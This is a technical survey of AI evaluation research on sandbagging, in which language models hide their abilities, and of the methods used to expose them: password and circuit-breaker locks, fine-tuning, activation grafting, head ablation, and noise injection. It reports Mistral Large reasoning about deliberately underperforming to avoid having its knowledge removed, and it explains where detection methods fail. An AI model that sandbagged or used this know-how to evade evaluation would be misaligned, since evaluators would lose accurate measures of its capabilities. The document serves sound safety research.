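Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locks may be easier to open than whatever would hide an ability in a real model. A locked model can follow the simple rule of answering well only when the password is present. Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about the locked models in their auditing game.

The locked models had also been trained directly on the good answers that fine-tuning was meant to recover, so those answers were probably easy to bring out even without the password. A real model might never have practised the dangerous task and might have to work out how to do it, so a few demonstrations might recover less of its ability. The authors therefore consider their results less informative about accidental underperformance than about deliberate sandbagging.

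Reinforcement learning may have had an unrealistic advantage too. The weak source had learned to imitate the strong one, so its answers resembled good ones and were sometimes right. A real model hiding an ability might never produce a correct answer by chance.

Another worry is that fine-tuning may change behaviour only superficially, so that further fine-tuning easily reverses it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple functions to a row of numbers. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others learned the task first and the lock afterwards. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number. Among models that learned the lock afterwards, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. How much ability fine-tuning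 recovers therefore depends on the strength of the lock as well as the evaluator's method, and nobody knows how strong the lock is in a real model.

Greenblatt and colleagues treat their study as moderate evidence against successful sandbagging on tasks with good demonstrations, and as weaker evidence on tasks where evaluators can only grade the answers.

### Different gaps from the same training

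The 2024 study's results show how a ranking of models could go wrong, although the study did not rank its locked models against each other. The residual gap was close to zero on three tasks with good demonstrations, larger on critiques, and often large when Llama-7B provided the demonstrations.

Suppose model A can solve 60% of the test problems but is holding back, while model B can solve 50% and does so when merely prompted. A is trained on demonstrations written by people who can solve 40%, and it then scores 45%. B appears to be ahead by 5 points, but A is actually ahead by 10. More demonstrations of the same quality would do little to close the 15-point gap between A's score and its ability.

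If B were also holding back, the same training might bring it to 43%. A would still correctly rank first, but its lead would shrink from 10 points to 2. The stronger model's score falls further short of its full ability because more of that ability is above the demonstrators' level. On a test of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3 points, so B could come out ahead by chance.

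Reinforcement learning can create a similar distortion without any demonstrators. If two models have equal hidden ability, but one imitates a 7-billion-parameter model and the other a 400-million-parameter model, training would probably recover more from the first because it starts with more correct answers. The second would look less capable only because it had underperformed more severely before training.

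An evaluator who ranks B above A could fine-tune A on B's answers. If B is stronger, its answers should bring out most of A's ability, provided that A can imitate them well. If A is secretly stronger, training on B's weaker answers will leave part of A's ability hidden. But the locked models trained on Llama-7B's answers scored higher than Llama-7B. If A does the same, it should overtake B, and the evaluator would have to withdraw the ranking. A model skilled at matching its demonstrator might instead stop at B's level, so a near tie after this training would not show that A had reached its limit.

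## Whether one elicitation method bounds what another can find

Training A on its rival's answers may still miss ability that a different method would bring out. Suppose A scores 52% after fine-tuning and 60% with an unusual prompt that supplies no knowledge. A's true capability is then at least 60%, so fine-tuning left at least 8 points hidden. A higher score from another method sets a minimum for g_A, as long as that method teaches A nothing. Lower scores from other methods are weaker evidence about g_A, because several methods can all miss the same ability.

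### Fine-tuning against unseen prompts

The main experimental support for treating a fine-tuned score as an upper bound comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The paper proposes testing language models under harsher conditions than they are expected to face in use. Users can only change the input, but evaluators can also tamper with the model by changing its weights or internal activity. If tampering brings out more capability than any prompt does, the score after tampering is a cautious estimate of what users could get the model to do.

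To test this, the researchers used eight "unlearning" methods to train copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways and measured its score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Most of these searched automatically for effective text, and one was a handwritten line that presented the questions as a verified answer key. The other six attacks tampered with the model, two of them by fine-tuning it on biology papers.

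The better of those two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then ran a harder check, using an AISI attack that only the AISI co-authors knew, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The bound therefore failed for about 8% of the models when someone else chose the prompt. All 65 models descend from one original, and the eight versions from any single training run resemble each other, so the evidence should be counted as closer to eight cases than to 65.

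The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy, in percent, for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU, which scrambles activity on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM, which trains the model to write as if ignorant | 24 | 38 | 71 |
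| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR, which trains against fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The unlearned models probably still had most of the recovered knowledge before tampering. Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, so it taught that model very little. A single training step on harmless biology papers raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods, and one such step can hardly teach a model hazardous biology.

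The first row is an exception to the upper bound. In the original model, where nobody had tried to hide anything, the best prompt attack beat the best tampering attack by 4 points. Some of that difference may come from picking the best of several attacks, but two errors of this size could erase an 8-point lead like the one in the earlier example of A and B.

The table also shows why having an upper bound for each model is not enough to rank them. With prompts alone, the RMU model scored higher than the rerouted model (34% against 28%), but after tampering it scored lower (57% against 66%). Both tampering scores are valid upper bounds on what these prompts reached, but the RMU model's is 23 points too high and the rerouted model's is 38 points too high. To show that model A is weaker than model B, an evaluator needs an upper bound for A and a lower bound for B.

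Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks could predict how well unseen prompts would work. The gentler attacks, such as deleting the least important weights or fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, were useful for this because their success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, including AISI's. When the researchers used four other attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on each model, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Fine-tuning on biology was usually more successful than the prompts, but its success correlated less closely with theirs.

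A bound on one test may not carry over to another. Success in tampering with a model on WMDP-Bio was a poor predictor of the model's score on AISI's own biology test, after allowing for the general correlation between the two tests. A second experiment used nine versions of the same Llama model. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

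### Locks designed to resist elicitation

A model can lose points for reasons other than forgetting. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a harder variety, circuit-broken models. An ordinary lock only changes which answers the model gives. Circuit-breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains the model so that whenever the password is missing, its internal activity no longer resembles the pattern that leads to a good answer.

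Le and colleagues reported that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a fixed quantity to a model's internal activity as it runs, could not. On code, only fine-tuning worked. They recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

Niyigaba and colleagues later ran several methods on the Mistral models that the study had released. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, with the team's own method in the last row. "Base" is the model before the developer trained it to follow instructions, and "instruct" is the model afterwards. A prefill is a short phrase that the evaluator writes at the start of the model's answer to commit the model to giving the correct option.

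| Method | Locked base | Locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No method has the highest score in every column. A prefill takes almost no effort and beats both kinds of fine-tuning on three of the four models, but it has the lowest score of any method on the fourth.

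Hofstätter and colleagues made the circuit-broken version of the base model by adding a second layer of training to the locked version, so the two probably have similar ability. When all the weights are fine-tuned, the locked version scores 28% and the circuit-broken version scores 58%. An evaluator who trusted these scores would conclude that the locked version was much weaker, but with the prefill the two score only 4 points apart.

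A larger fine-tuning effort might have closed the 30-point difference. But it would be hard to tell from a fine-tuned score of 28% alone that a different method would have doubled it.

### Setting an activation to its honest value

Le and colleagues' method, reference-grafting, brings out hidden ability without changing any weights. As a language model reads a question, each layer produces an activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the next layer uses. The evaluator records activations while the model answers honestly and while it sandbags, then averages each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v, along which the two states differ.

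Each activation h lies some distance along v. Grafting removes that distance and substitutes t*, the average distance in the honest state:

new h = h − (h·v)v + t*v

where v has length 1. Everything about the activation that has nothing to do with v stays as it was. The edit also carries no information about the answer to a particular question, because t* is the same number for all of them.

In a locked Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average position along v was −28 in the locked state and +68 with the password. When the researchers moved it gradually from one value to the other, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance, rose sharply at around +31, and then levelled off. A weaker edit, such as setting the position to zero or adding a fixed push that is too small, can therefore fail completely because it stops short of the threshold. Le and colleagues argue that this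 is why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*.

The choice of layers matters too. The method searches for up to five layers to edit, choosing those where edits bring the model's answers closest to its honest ones. On three locked models, editing five random layers recovered 74% to 82% of the hidden ability, while editing the chosen layers recovered 97% to 100%. Editing nearly all the candidate layers of Llama-3-8B recovered only 45%, apparently because so many edits disrupted the model.

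With the right layers, grafting matched fine-tuning on the eleven models the team had locked itself, recovering 94% to 101% of the gap. A figure above 100% means the edited model slightly outscored the model with the password. Results varied more on models locked by others. Grafting recovered 99% on the released Mistral-7B-Instruct from *The Elicitation Game* and 94% on its base version, but only 44% on the released Gemma-2-9B.

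Grafting recovered 99% on a Gemma-2-9B that the team locked itself, so the 44% doesn't appear to be a property of the Gemma family. The same model can evidently be easy or hard to unlock depending on how it was locked. For code, grafting recovered 92% to 105% on three models built for programming and 39% on Qwen3-4B, a general model. Grafting also damaged Qwen3-4B, whose success rate with the password fell by 22 points.

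Grafting failed on a circuit-broken Qwen model. It left the score slightly lower than before, at −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. More elaborate edits that rebuilt the honest activations almost exactly recovered at most 2%. The rerouting acts again at later layers every time the model runs, so it undoes corrections made at earlier layers. The model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of the original when given the password.

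This is the strongest counterexample to treating the highest score from several methods as an upper bound. An evaluator without the password could have taken the highest of these scores and still missed about four fifths of the hidden ability. Other attacks might have worked. Le and colleagues cite earlier work that broke circuit-breaking by adjusting a model's input separately for each question. In the unlearning experiments, fine-tuning raised a rerouted model's score from 26% to 66%. An evaluator facing a new model wouldn't know which of these cases the model resembled.

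How the test reads an answer can also change the result. On the released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery of coherent answers was 35%. The second figure is the relevant one for a danger that depends on writing usable instructions.

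### Finding an honest reference

The researchers knew the password, so they could switch each model into its honest state and record it. An evaluator with the password would not need to graft anything. Le and colleagues acknowledge that getting a trustworthy honest reference is the hard part of using the method on a real model.

Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs were enough to find the direction, and the pairs could come from a different subject. A direction measured on school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden ability on hazardous biology, so an evaluator might collect the honest examples from a harmless test.

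But a direction found in one model works on another only if the sandbagging arises in the same way in both. The direction from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost none of the lost performance in a model trained to underperform without a password, and the two models' directions were nearly perpendicular. The direction is also harder to find in a model that sandbags only on dangerous tests, because its answers on harmless tests are all honest, so there are no sandbagged answers to compare them with. When the team estimated the direction from a harmless test, without using the password, it recovered about 28% of the performance gap.

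In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) replaced the honest reference with a few questions whose answers are known. Their method calculates one change to the activations that makes the model rank the right option first on all of these questions, then grafts the result as if it had come from an honest run. They tested it on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, each locked once by a prompt and once by training. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy on a school science test rose from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%.

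The calculated direction was nearly perpendicular to the honest one, so the method had found another route to correct answers. This makes it useful where the honest route fails, but it also raises the question of whether the method teaches the model an ability instead of revealing one. Like fine-tuning, it searches for whatever change produces right answers. It can store much less new knowledge, since it adjusts only 3,584 numbers on the Qwen model, compared with about 10 million for fine-tuning. With a single labelled question, it often learned only to repeat a letter. But all six models already had the ability, so the experiment can't show what the method would do to a model that lacked it.

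Niyigaba and colleagues used a different substitute for the locked Mistral models, treating the model with a prefill as the honest state and the same model without one as the sandbagging state. This helps only if the prefill at least partly works, in which case the evaluator would already have seen the higher score it produced.

All these methods need access to the model's internal activity. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with this access can usually fine-tune the model too. It adds that a bad actor who knows where sandbagging happens could use that knowledge to train a model that resists such edits. Grafting is mainly useful to an evaluator as a check on fine-tuning, because the two can fail on different models.

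### Switching off attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the heads most involved in sandbagging. They recorded every head's output on 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions to underperform. They counted two heads as connected if the pair ranked in the top quarter for how strongly their outputs varied together. They then sorted the heads into densely connected groups and picked out the heads that lost the most connections within their group when the model sandbagged.

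Switching these heads off undid much of the underperformance. On MMLU, Mistral-24B rose from 24% to 53% and Qwen3-32B from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points in the main comparisons, so the selected heads seem to matter little for ordinary answers.

A second version of the method trains a small set of numbers that adjust the selected heads, using the same demonstrations as fine-tuning. With four demonstrations, this version had a higher average score than fine-tuning on all four models and all three tests. The two differed more in reliability. Across five runs on Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of the MMLU score was 19 points for full fine-tuning and 1.3 for this version. With sixteen demonstrations, fine-tuning was far steadier, and it scored higher than this version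 on that model and test.

Switching off selected heads does poorly on some locks. On one of the maths models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, it produced an accuracy of 11%, although fine-tuning had recovered nearly all the hidden ability from their maths locks in 2024. So neither method is always better than the other.

### Rankings that change with the method

An elicitation method that misses some of a model's ability can still rank models correctly if it misses about the same amount in each. The Activation Flow experiments include a pair of models for which the amounts differ. The table gives the percent accuracy of these two models, which training had locked. Methods that need labelled questions used 40.

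| Condition | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with the password | 89 | 91 |
| Locked | 2 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning | 91 | 70 |
| Honest graft at a single layer | 91 | 2 |
| Activation Flow | 88 | 72 |

Mistral and Llama are practically equal, since a difference of 2 points on 100 questions could easily be chance, but all three elicitation methods put Llama well ahead. After fine-tuning, Llama leads by 21 points, but Mistral has a residual gap of 21 points and Llama has apparently gained 2 from training. Llama's true lead is therefore 21 − 21 − 2 = −2 points. The condition for certifying that Mistral is weaker requires a lead of more than 23 points, which the fine-tuned scores narrowly miss. An evaluator without the password would see only the 21-point lead.

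Mistral's 70% is an average of two runs, each with a different set of 40 questions. Its standard error is 23 points, so one run must have reached about 93% and the other about 47%. The better run recovered everything. An evaluator who wants to call a model weaker is much safer using its highest score among repeated runs than its average.

The single-layer graft recovers all of Llama's ability and none of Mistral's, so a method that works on one model family can badly mislead an evaluator about another. But Le and colleagues recovered 99% from a different locked Mistral by editing several layers, so the graft's failure is not a fixed trait of the Mistral family, just as the 44% was not a fixed trait of Gemma. A simpler edit that sets the position along v to zero varied even more in their experiments. It recovered 101% of the gap on Gemma-2-27B and 6% on Qwen2.5-32B, although both models scored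 above 95% with their passwords. An evaluator cannot apply a standard correction for each family, because the lock, the layers and the training data also affect recovery.

The ranking can also reverse when the models underperform only because they were prompted to. Niyigaba and colleagues report these MMLU scores, in percent, for two models.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
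| Five worked examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | Qwen |
| Five examples, with selected heads off | 19.4 | 76.5 | Qwen |
| Fine-tuning, 4 demonstrations | 68.1 | 63.6 | Mistral |
| Fine-tuning, 16 demonstrations | 67.9 | 73.8 | Qwen |
| Trained heads, 4 demonstrations | 71.4 | 70.3 | Mistral |
| Trained heads, 16 demonstrations | 72.7 | 71.5 | Mistral |

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen scores about 6 points higher than Mistral under fine-tuning, while Mistral scores about 1 point higher under the head method. Neither method is obviously the better guide. With prompting alone, the difference between the models would look enormous, but nearly all of it disappears once training brings out Mistral's ability.

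### What an upper bound can mean

In practice, an upper bound from elicitation is the highest score that any method tried so far has reached. It does not directly limit what untried methods could score. To extend it to them, an evaluator needs evidence of the kind Che and colleagues collected, which comes from setting some methods aside and checking how often, and by how much, they beat the rest. That evidence supports a fairly tight bound for unseen prompts on unlearned versions of one Llama model. The same check does not support a tight bound on the locked Mistral models, where a prompt with five worked examples beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin.

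To rank the models, the evaluator should therefore take A's highest score from any method, and B's highest from the methods that teach the model little or nothing. Picking B's best method favours lucky runs, so the evaluator should test that method again on new questions. B's score must then exceed A's highest score by more than untried methods might add to A's.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that Mistral-24B is weaker than Qwen3-32B. Mistral's highest score in the table is 72.7%. Qwen reaches 76.5% with five worked examples and some heads switched off, a method that probably taught it little. Qwen's lead is therefore 3.8 points, before allowing for sampling error. With 16 demonstrations, moving from fine-tuning to trained heads raised Mistral's score by 4.8 points, so one more method that helped as much would reverse the ranking.

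## Noise injection: honest models from different families respond differently

In noise injection, the evaluator makes small random changes to a model's weights and tests it again. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't require good answers to train on, and unlike grafting, it doesn't require an example of the model behaving honestly. Random damage should lower the score of an honest model, meaning one that already shows all its ability. If a model is holding back, the damage may disable whatever suppresses the right answers before it destroys the ability to give them, in which case the score rises.

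Honest models differ in how much their scores rise when noise is added. If an evaluator has ranked A below B and sees no unusual rise after adding noise to A, they need to know how much an honest model like A would gain from the same noise before concluding that A has no hidden capability.

### Measuring the response to noise

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. For every weight in the model, they draw a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero and add it to the weight. The standard deviation of the distribution, σ, sets the strength of the noise. They start at σ = 0 and go up to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drawing fresh noise and running the whole capability test at each step. Above 0.01, the models' answers stop making sense. They repeat the sweep with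 five random seeds, which gives about 500 noised copies, and then calculate the improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score among the noised copies / score without noise

If a model scores 40% without noise and its best noised copy scores 60%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that no noised copy scored higher than the original. The evaluator must be able to change the weights but does not need to see them.

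Most of the underperforming models in the study were simply told to get answers wrong. Two others were password-locked, and Mistral Large, the biggest model, was given a note containing a reason to do badly. For these three, the researchers put the noise into a small add-on to the model, which runs faster, and used a formula to convert between the two noise scales. They checked that formula on one model and one test.

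### Ratios by model family

Each cell in the table gives the honest ratio first and the underperforming ratio second. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and GSM8K is a set of maths word problems. For the locked models, the honest ratio is the one measured with the password.

| Model | AI2 | WMDP | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.030 / 1.974 | 1.074 / 1.178 | 1.055 / 1.450 | 1.143 / 1.797 |
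| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.000 / 2.737 | 1.047 / 2.039 | 1.026 / 1.564 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 1.067 / 2.442 | 1.045 / 2.481 | 1.055 / 1.521 | 1.000 / 1.857 |
| Mistral-7B, locked | – | 1.01 / 3.12 | – | – |
| Mistral Large | – | – | – | 1.075 / 1.515 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.010 / 1.387 | 1.049 / 1.758 | 1.000 / 1.270 | – |
| Phi-3-small | 1.020 / 1.535 | 1.034 / 1.198 | 1.045 / 1.510 | – |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.028 / 10.286 | 1.049 / 2.581 | 1.042 / 2.250 | – |
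| DeepSeek Math 7B, locked | – | – | – | 1.000 / 5.000 |

In every cell, the underperforming model gained more from noise than the honest one. The same was true of Llama-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the ratios were 1.05 and 1.21.

The honest ratios vary with both the model and the test. Honest Mistral-7B gained more than honest Llama-3-8B on AI2 but less on WMDP. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so they are probably real. The largest difference, 1.143 against 1.000 on GSM8K, is the least certain, because the standard error of Llama's figure is 0.08. Ratios also differ within a family. On MMLU, Phi-3-small's was 1.045 and Phi-3-mini's was 1.000, a bigger difference than the one between Llama and Mistral on AI2. The noise baseline therefore has to be specific to the test and probably to the size of the model, not just to the family.

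The underperforming ratios are even harder to compare between families because the instructions differed. The researchers told Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions wrong. They told the Phi-3 models to get the "vast majority" wrong and said the future of humanity depended on it. A model that follows the second instruction starts from a lower score and has more room to rise.

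Phi-3-medium's ratio on AI2 was 10.286. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25%, so noise that only made the model forget its instructions and guess would already have produced a ratio above 2.5. The reported ratio would fit a rise from 7% to 72%, which guessing could not explain, but a ratio of 2.5 from such a low start might reflect no knowledge. The evaluator therefore has to look at the noised score as well as the ratio.

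### Mistral Large and the developer's note

Mistral Large was the only model in the study that was not told to underperform. It was instructed to do its best. While looking through files for the test questions, it found a note warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 5% on arithmetic and would remove its knowledge of the subject. In the control version, the threat was against models that did badly.

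With the first note, the model solved 20 of 30 GSM8K problems. Two of its noised copies solved all 30. If a copy had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, it would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries, so picking the best of a few hundred copies cannot explain this result. The unnoised model often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to stay under the threshold, while the two copies that solved every problem did not mention the note's incentives.

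This is good evidence that noise can expose a model that decides in its reasoning to underperform. But it comes from only one model on 30 problems, in a setting that Tice and colleagues describe as brittle. Removing a phrase about its answers being monitored restored full performance. The model also openly stated its intention to underperform, so anyone reading its reasoning would have noticed without using noise.

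### Why honest ratios differ

The ratio depends on the starting score. Ten extra points take a model from 20% to 30%, a ratio of 1.5, or from 80% to 90%, a ratio of 1.125. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a model that starts at 93% cannot have a ratio above 1.075. That is the ratio for Mistral Large when it is honest, so its score may have had no room left to rise. If noise adds five points to each of two honest models, one starting at 25% and the other at 75%, their ratios are 1.2 and 1.07, so the weaker model, which is A in a ranking, looks more suspicious.

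Taylor and colleagues compared the effects of prompts using the odds ratio, which has no ceiling. It divides the odds of a right answer after the change by the odds before it. The rise from 20% to 30% gives 1.7 and the rise from 80% to 90% gives 2.25, so this measure reverses the order of the two gains. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

Taking the best of 500 copies also pushes the ratio above 1. Suppose an honest model scores 70%, and gentle noise leaves its average score unchanged but flips a few borderline answers, so that the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 500 copies will score about 76%, a ratio of 1.09. If only 100 of the copies have noise gentle enough to leave the average unchanged, the best will score about 75%, a ratio of 1.07. All but one of the honest ratios in the table are about this size or smaller,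 so luck might account for most of them. Tice and colleagues used shortened versions of MMLU and AI2, which makes lucky scores more likely.

An evaluator can check whether the best copies scored well by luck by testing them again on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) did this for 18 models. It tried 300 random weight changes on each model, at several noise scales, and kept the 20 copies with the highest scores on one set of questions. On average, about a fifth of a model's 20 copies still beat the original model on new GSM8K problems, and for six of the models none did.

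Some of the gains did survive. Tice and colleagues assume that noise will substantially improve an honest model only in very rare cases. But Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random Gaussian changes to the weights can substantially improve ordinary pretrained models on many tasks, and that such improvements are common around large models. An improved copy tends to be better at one task and worse at others. If this holds generally, larger honest models should have higher noise baselines. In the table, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ratio was about 0.03 lower than the small Llama model's on each of three tests. But each ratio was measured only once, and the larger model may have had less room to improve.

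The improvement may not depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the weights frozen, added a fixed random bias to the numbers from which the model picks each word, and found similar gains. An honest model might therefore gain just because the noise shifts which words or answer options it tends to pick. An evaluator could add the same kind of bias to A as a control. If this raises A's score as much as weight noise does, the rise from weight noise is weaker evidence that the noise broke a mechanism for underperforming.

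The same noise setting also damages models with different typical weights by different amounts, because σ is an absolute quantity. Noise of 0.001 is a tenth the size of a weight of 0.01, but only a fiftieth the size of a weight of 0.05. In experiments on MMLU, Tice and colleagues got the best results at σ = 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B and σ = 0.0004 for Mistral-7B. For the locked Mistral-7B, they narrowed the sweep to between 0 and 0.001. If a model breaks down above 0.001, only ten of the hundred levels in the standard sweep are useful. This makes an honest model less likely to get a high score by luck, but it also makes the sweep less likely to detect an underperforming model.

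### Weaker results on locked models

Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game at AISI in which one team tried to identify models that another had trained to underperform. They then tested noise on two locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. They put the noise in a small add-on and divided the best score with noise by the average score without it, so that one unlucky run could not inflate the ratio. They first confirmed that their version worked on models instructed to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2.

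The locked models responded much less. Their average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so the lock does seem to affect how the models respond to noise. But the ratios varied more from task to task (with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076) than the two averages differed. On two of the tests, one locked model reached a ratio of about 1.25, but its score often rose almost as much when the researchers supplied the password.

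The average for underperforming models here, 1.094, is lower than the 1.143 of honest Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. The two numbers come from different models, tests and forms of noise, so they do not prove that honest and underperforming models overlap under any one procedure. But a cut-off from one study cannot be used in the other. If AISI's ratios followed bell curves with the reported spreads, a cut-off of 1.143 would miss about two thirds of the underperforming cases. A cut-off of 1.08 would still miss nearly half of them and would flag almost three in ten honest cases.

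Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the model's score had fallen below that of the original Llama. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was much the same whether or not the model had the password. The ratio therefore seems to reflect any ability that a model fails to show, whether or not it is sandbagging. This makes it a poor sandbagging detector but is an advantage for ranking, because the residual gap g_A includes accidental shortfalls as well as deliberate ones.

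In August 2026, Le and colleagues tested eleven models they had locked, which hid between 77 and 98 percentage points of performance. Noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the hidden performance, while fine-tuning recovered nearly all of it.

A small recovery can still produce a large improvement ratio. Recovering 3% of the 90-point gap on Qwen3-8B adds 2.7 points. If the locked model started at 5%, its ratio would be 1.54, slightly higher than the ratio for Mistral Large, which recovered completely. Tice and colleagues' ratios of 5.0 and 3.12 for their two locked models therefore do not show how much of the hidden ability came back. Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from how they measured recovery.

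Noise has also had mixed results on the DeepSeek maths model. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) used 32 problems from MATH to test a maths model that he and Greenblatt had locked for their earlier study. He added noise to the model's activations instead of its weights. When the model always picked the most probable next word, noise did not help. When it sampled its words at random, the best of 100 noise patterns gave a small improvement. He then used the noised model to generate answers for expert iteration, the reinforcement-learning method that had unlocked other locked models, but the noise never really helped.

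Roger calls the overall results "lukewarm". Noise had a large effect on simple arithmetic when he told an ordinary Qwen model to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes, but only a moderate effect when the model reasoned step by step. Random noise may be an inefficient way to search for changes that restore performance. A reader commented that a trained change to the activations had raised a locked DeepSeek model's MATH score from 3% to 23%. Another kind of model organism provides some support for noise. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning and saw their accuracy rise temporarily at moderate noise levels.

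### Working without an honest baseline

Tice and colleagues argue that the rise in an underperforming model is distinctive enough that an evaluator does not need an honest model for comparison, which they say a real evaluator would not have. Their table narrowly supports this claim. The lowest average ratio for an underperforming model is 1.178 and the highest for an honest model is 1.143, so a cut-off of 1.16 would separate the two groups. But an evaluator could not have known to choose 1.16 without measuring the honest models. The gap of 0.035 is also less than half the standard error of the highest honest average.

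The researchers trained a classifier to label a model as honest or underperforming from its improvement ratio alone. They tested it on each model in turn after training it on all the others. The best classifier had an average accuracy of 96.2% across models, compared with 86.7% for a simpler one that amounts to a single cut-off. The best classifier did worst on Phi-3-small and Llama-3-8B, with 90% accuracy on each, and the researchers suggest that false alarms on GSM8K caused the errors on Llama.

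This classifier uses honest baselines from other models, but the test doesn't show that such baselines carry over to a new family. When the researchers left out one Phi-3 model, two others stayed in the training data, and related models also stayed when they left out a Llama or Mistral model. DeepSeek was the only family they left out completely, and it supplied just ten results, five of them from a locked model with an average ratio of 5.

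Almost all the underperforming models in the training data also had instructions to do badly, and AISI found such instructions much easier to disrupt than its own locks. The claim that an evaluator needs no baseline is reasonable when the ratio is 2 or more and the resulting score is well above guessing. Honest models and AISI's locked models both have ratios between about 1.0 and 1.2, so a ratio in that range means little without a baseline.

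### What a flat response adds to a ranking

To certify that A is weaker than B, an evaluator needs a limit on g_A, and a flat response to noise does not provide that limit. Adding noise barely changed the scores of Le and colleagues' models, even though those scores were at least 77 points below what the models could achieve. That gap is far larger than one model's lead over the other in most comparisons.

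Noise injection is also less likely to reveal small gaps. In the earlier example, A scored 52% and B scored 60%, so A would match B if it were hiding 8 points. If noise recovered half of them, A's best copy would score 56%, a ratio of 1.08, which is about what honest models in the table reach. Tice and colleagues found something similar when they told Llama-3-8B to get no more than a certain percentage of AI2 questions right. Noise raised the score by more than 10% whenever the limit was below 70%. With limits of 70% or more, the model's performance looked normal, since it could score only about 75% without a limit. Noise therefore works best on gaps so large that an evaluator might notice them by other means, rather than on the small gaps that decide a close ranking, where it works worst.

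A flat response makes some kinds of underperformance less likely, especially underperformance caused by an instruction or a note in the model's files. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that A is underperforming, split evenly between a kind that noise would certainly expose and a kind that it cannot detect. If honest models never respond, a flat result lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%. All of that 11% is the kind that noise cannot detect, and the hidden gap could still be as large as before.

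A rise in score after adding noise is more informative than no change. If A's best noised copy keeps its higher score on new questions, someone with access to the weights can get that score from A, and the evaluator should use it as A's score in the comparison. This process can teach A very little, because random noise contains no answers to the test and choosing the best of 500 copies uses at most about 9 bits of information.

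Evaluators could make a flat result more useful by building a baseline for A's family. They would test several honest models from that family whose starting scores on the same test are close to A's, using the same questions, number of copies and form of noise for each. Equal values of σ can do unequal damage, so the noise levels should be matched by their effect, for instance by how much they lower scores on a harmless test. Evaluators should choose the best copies using half of the questions and score them on the other half, which removes most of the effect of luck. The baseline would be a range of ratios for that family, test and starting score.

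Finding models known to be honest is harder. Taylor and colleagues doubt that an auditor would have a known-benign version of the model with similar ability. Earlier versions usually have different scores. The evaluator could use A itself after fine-tuning, but that assumes fine-tuning removed any underperformance, which the noise test was supposed to check.

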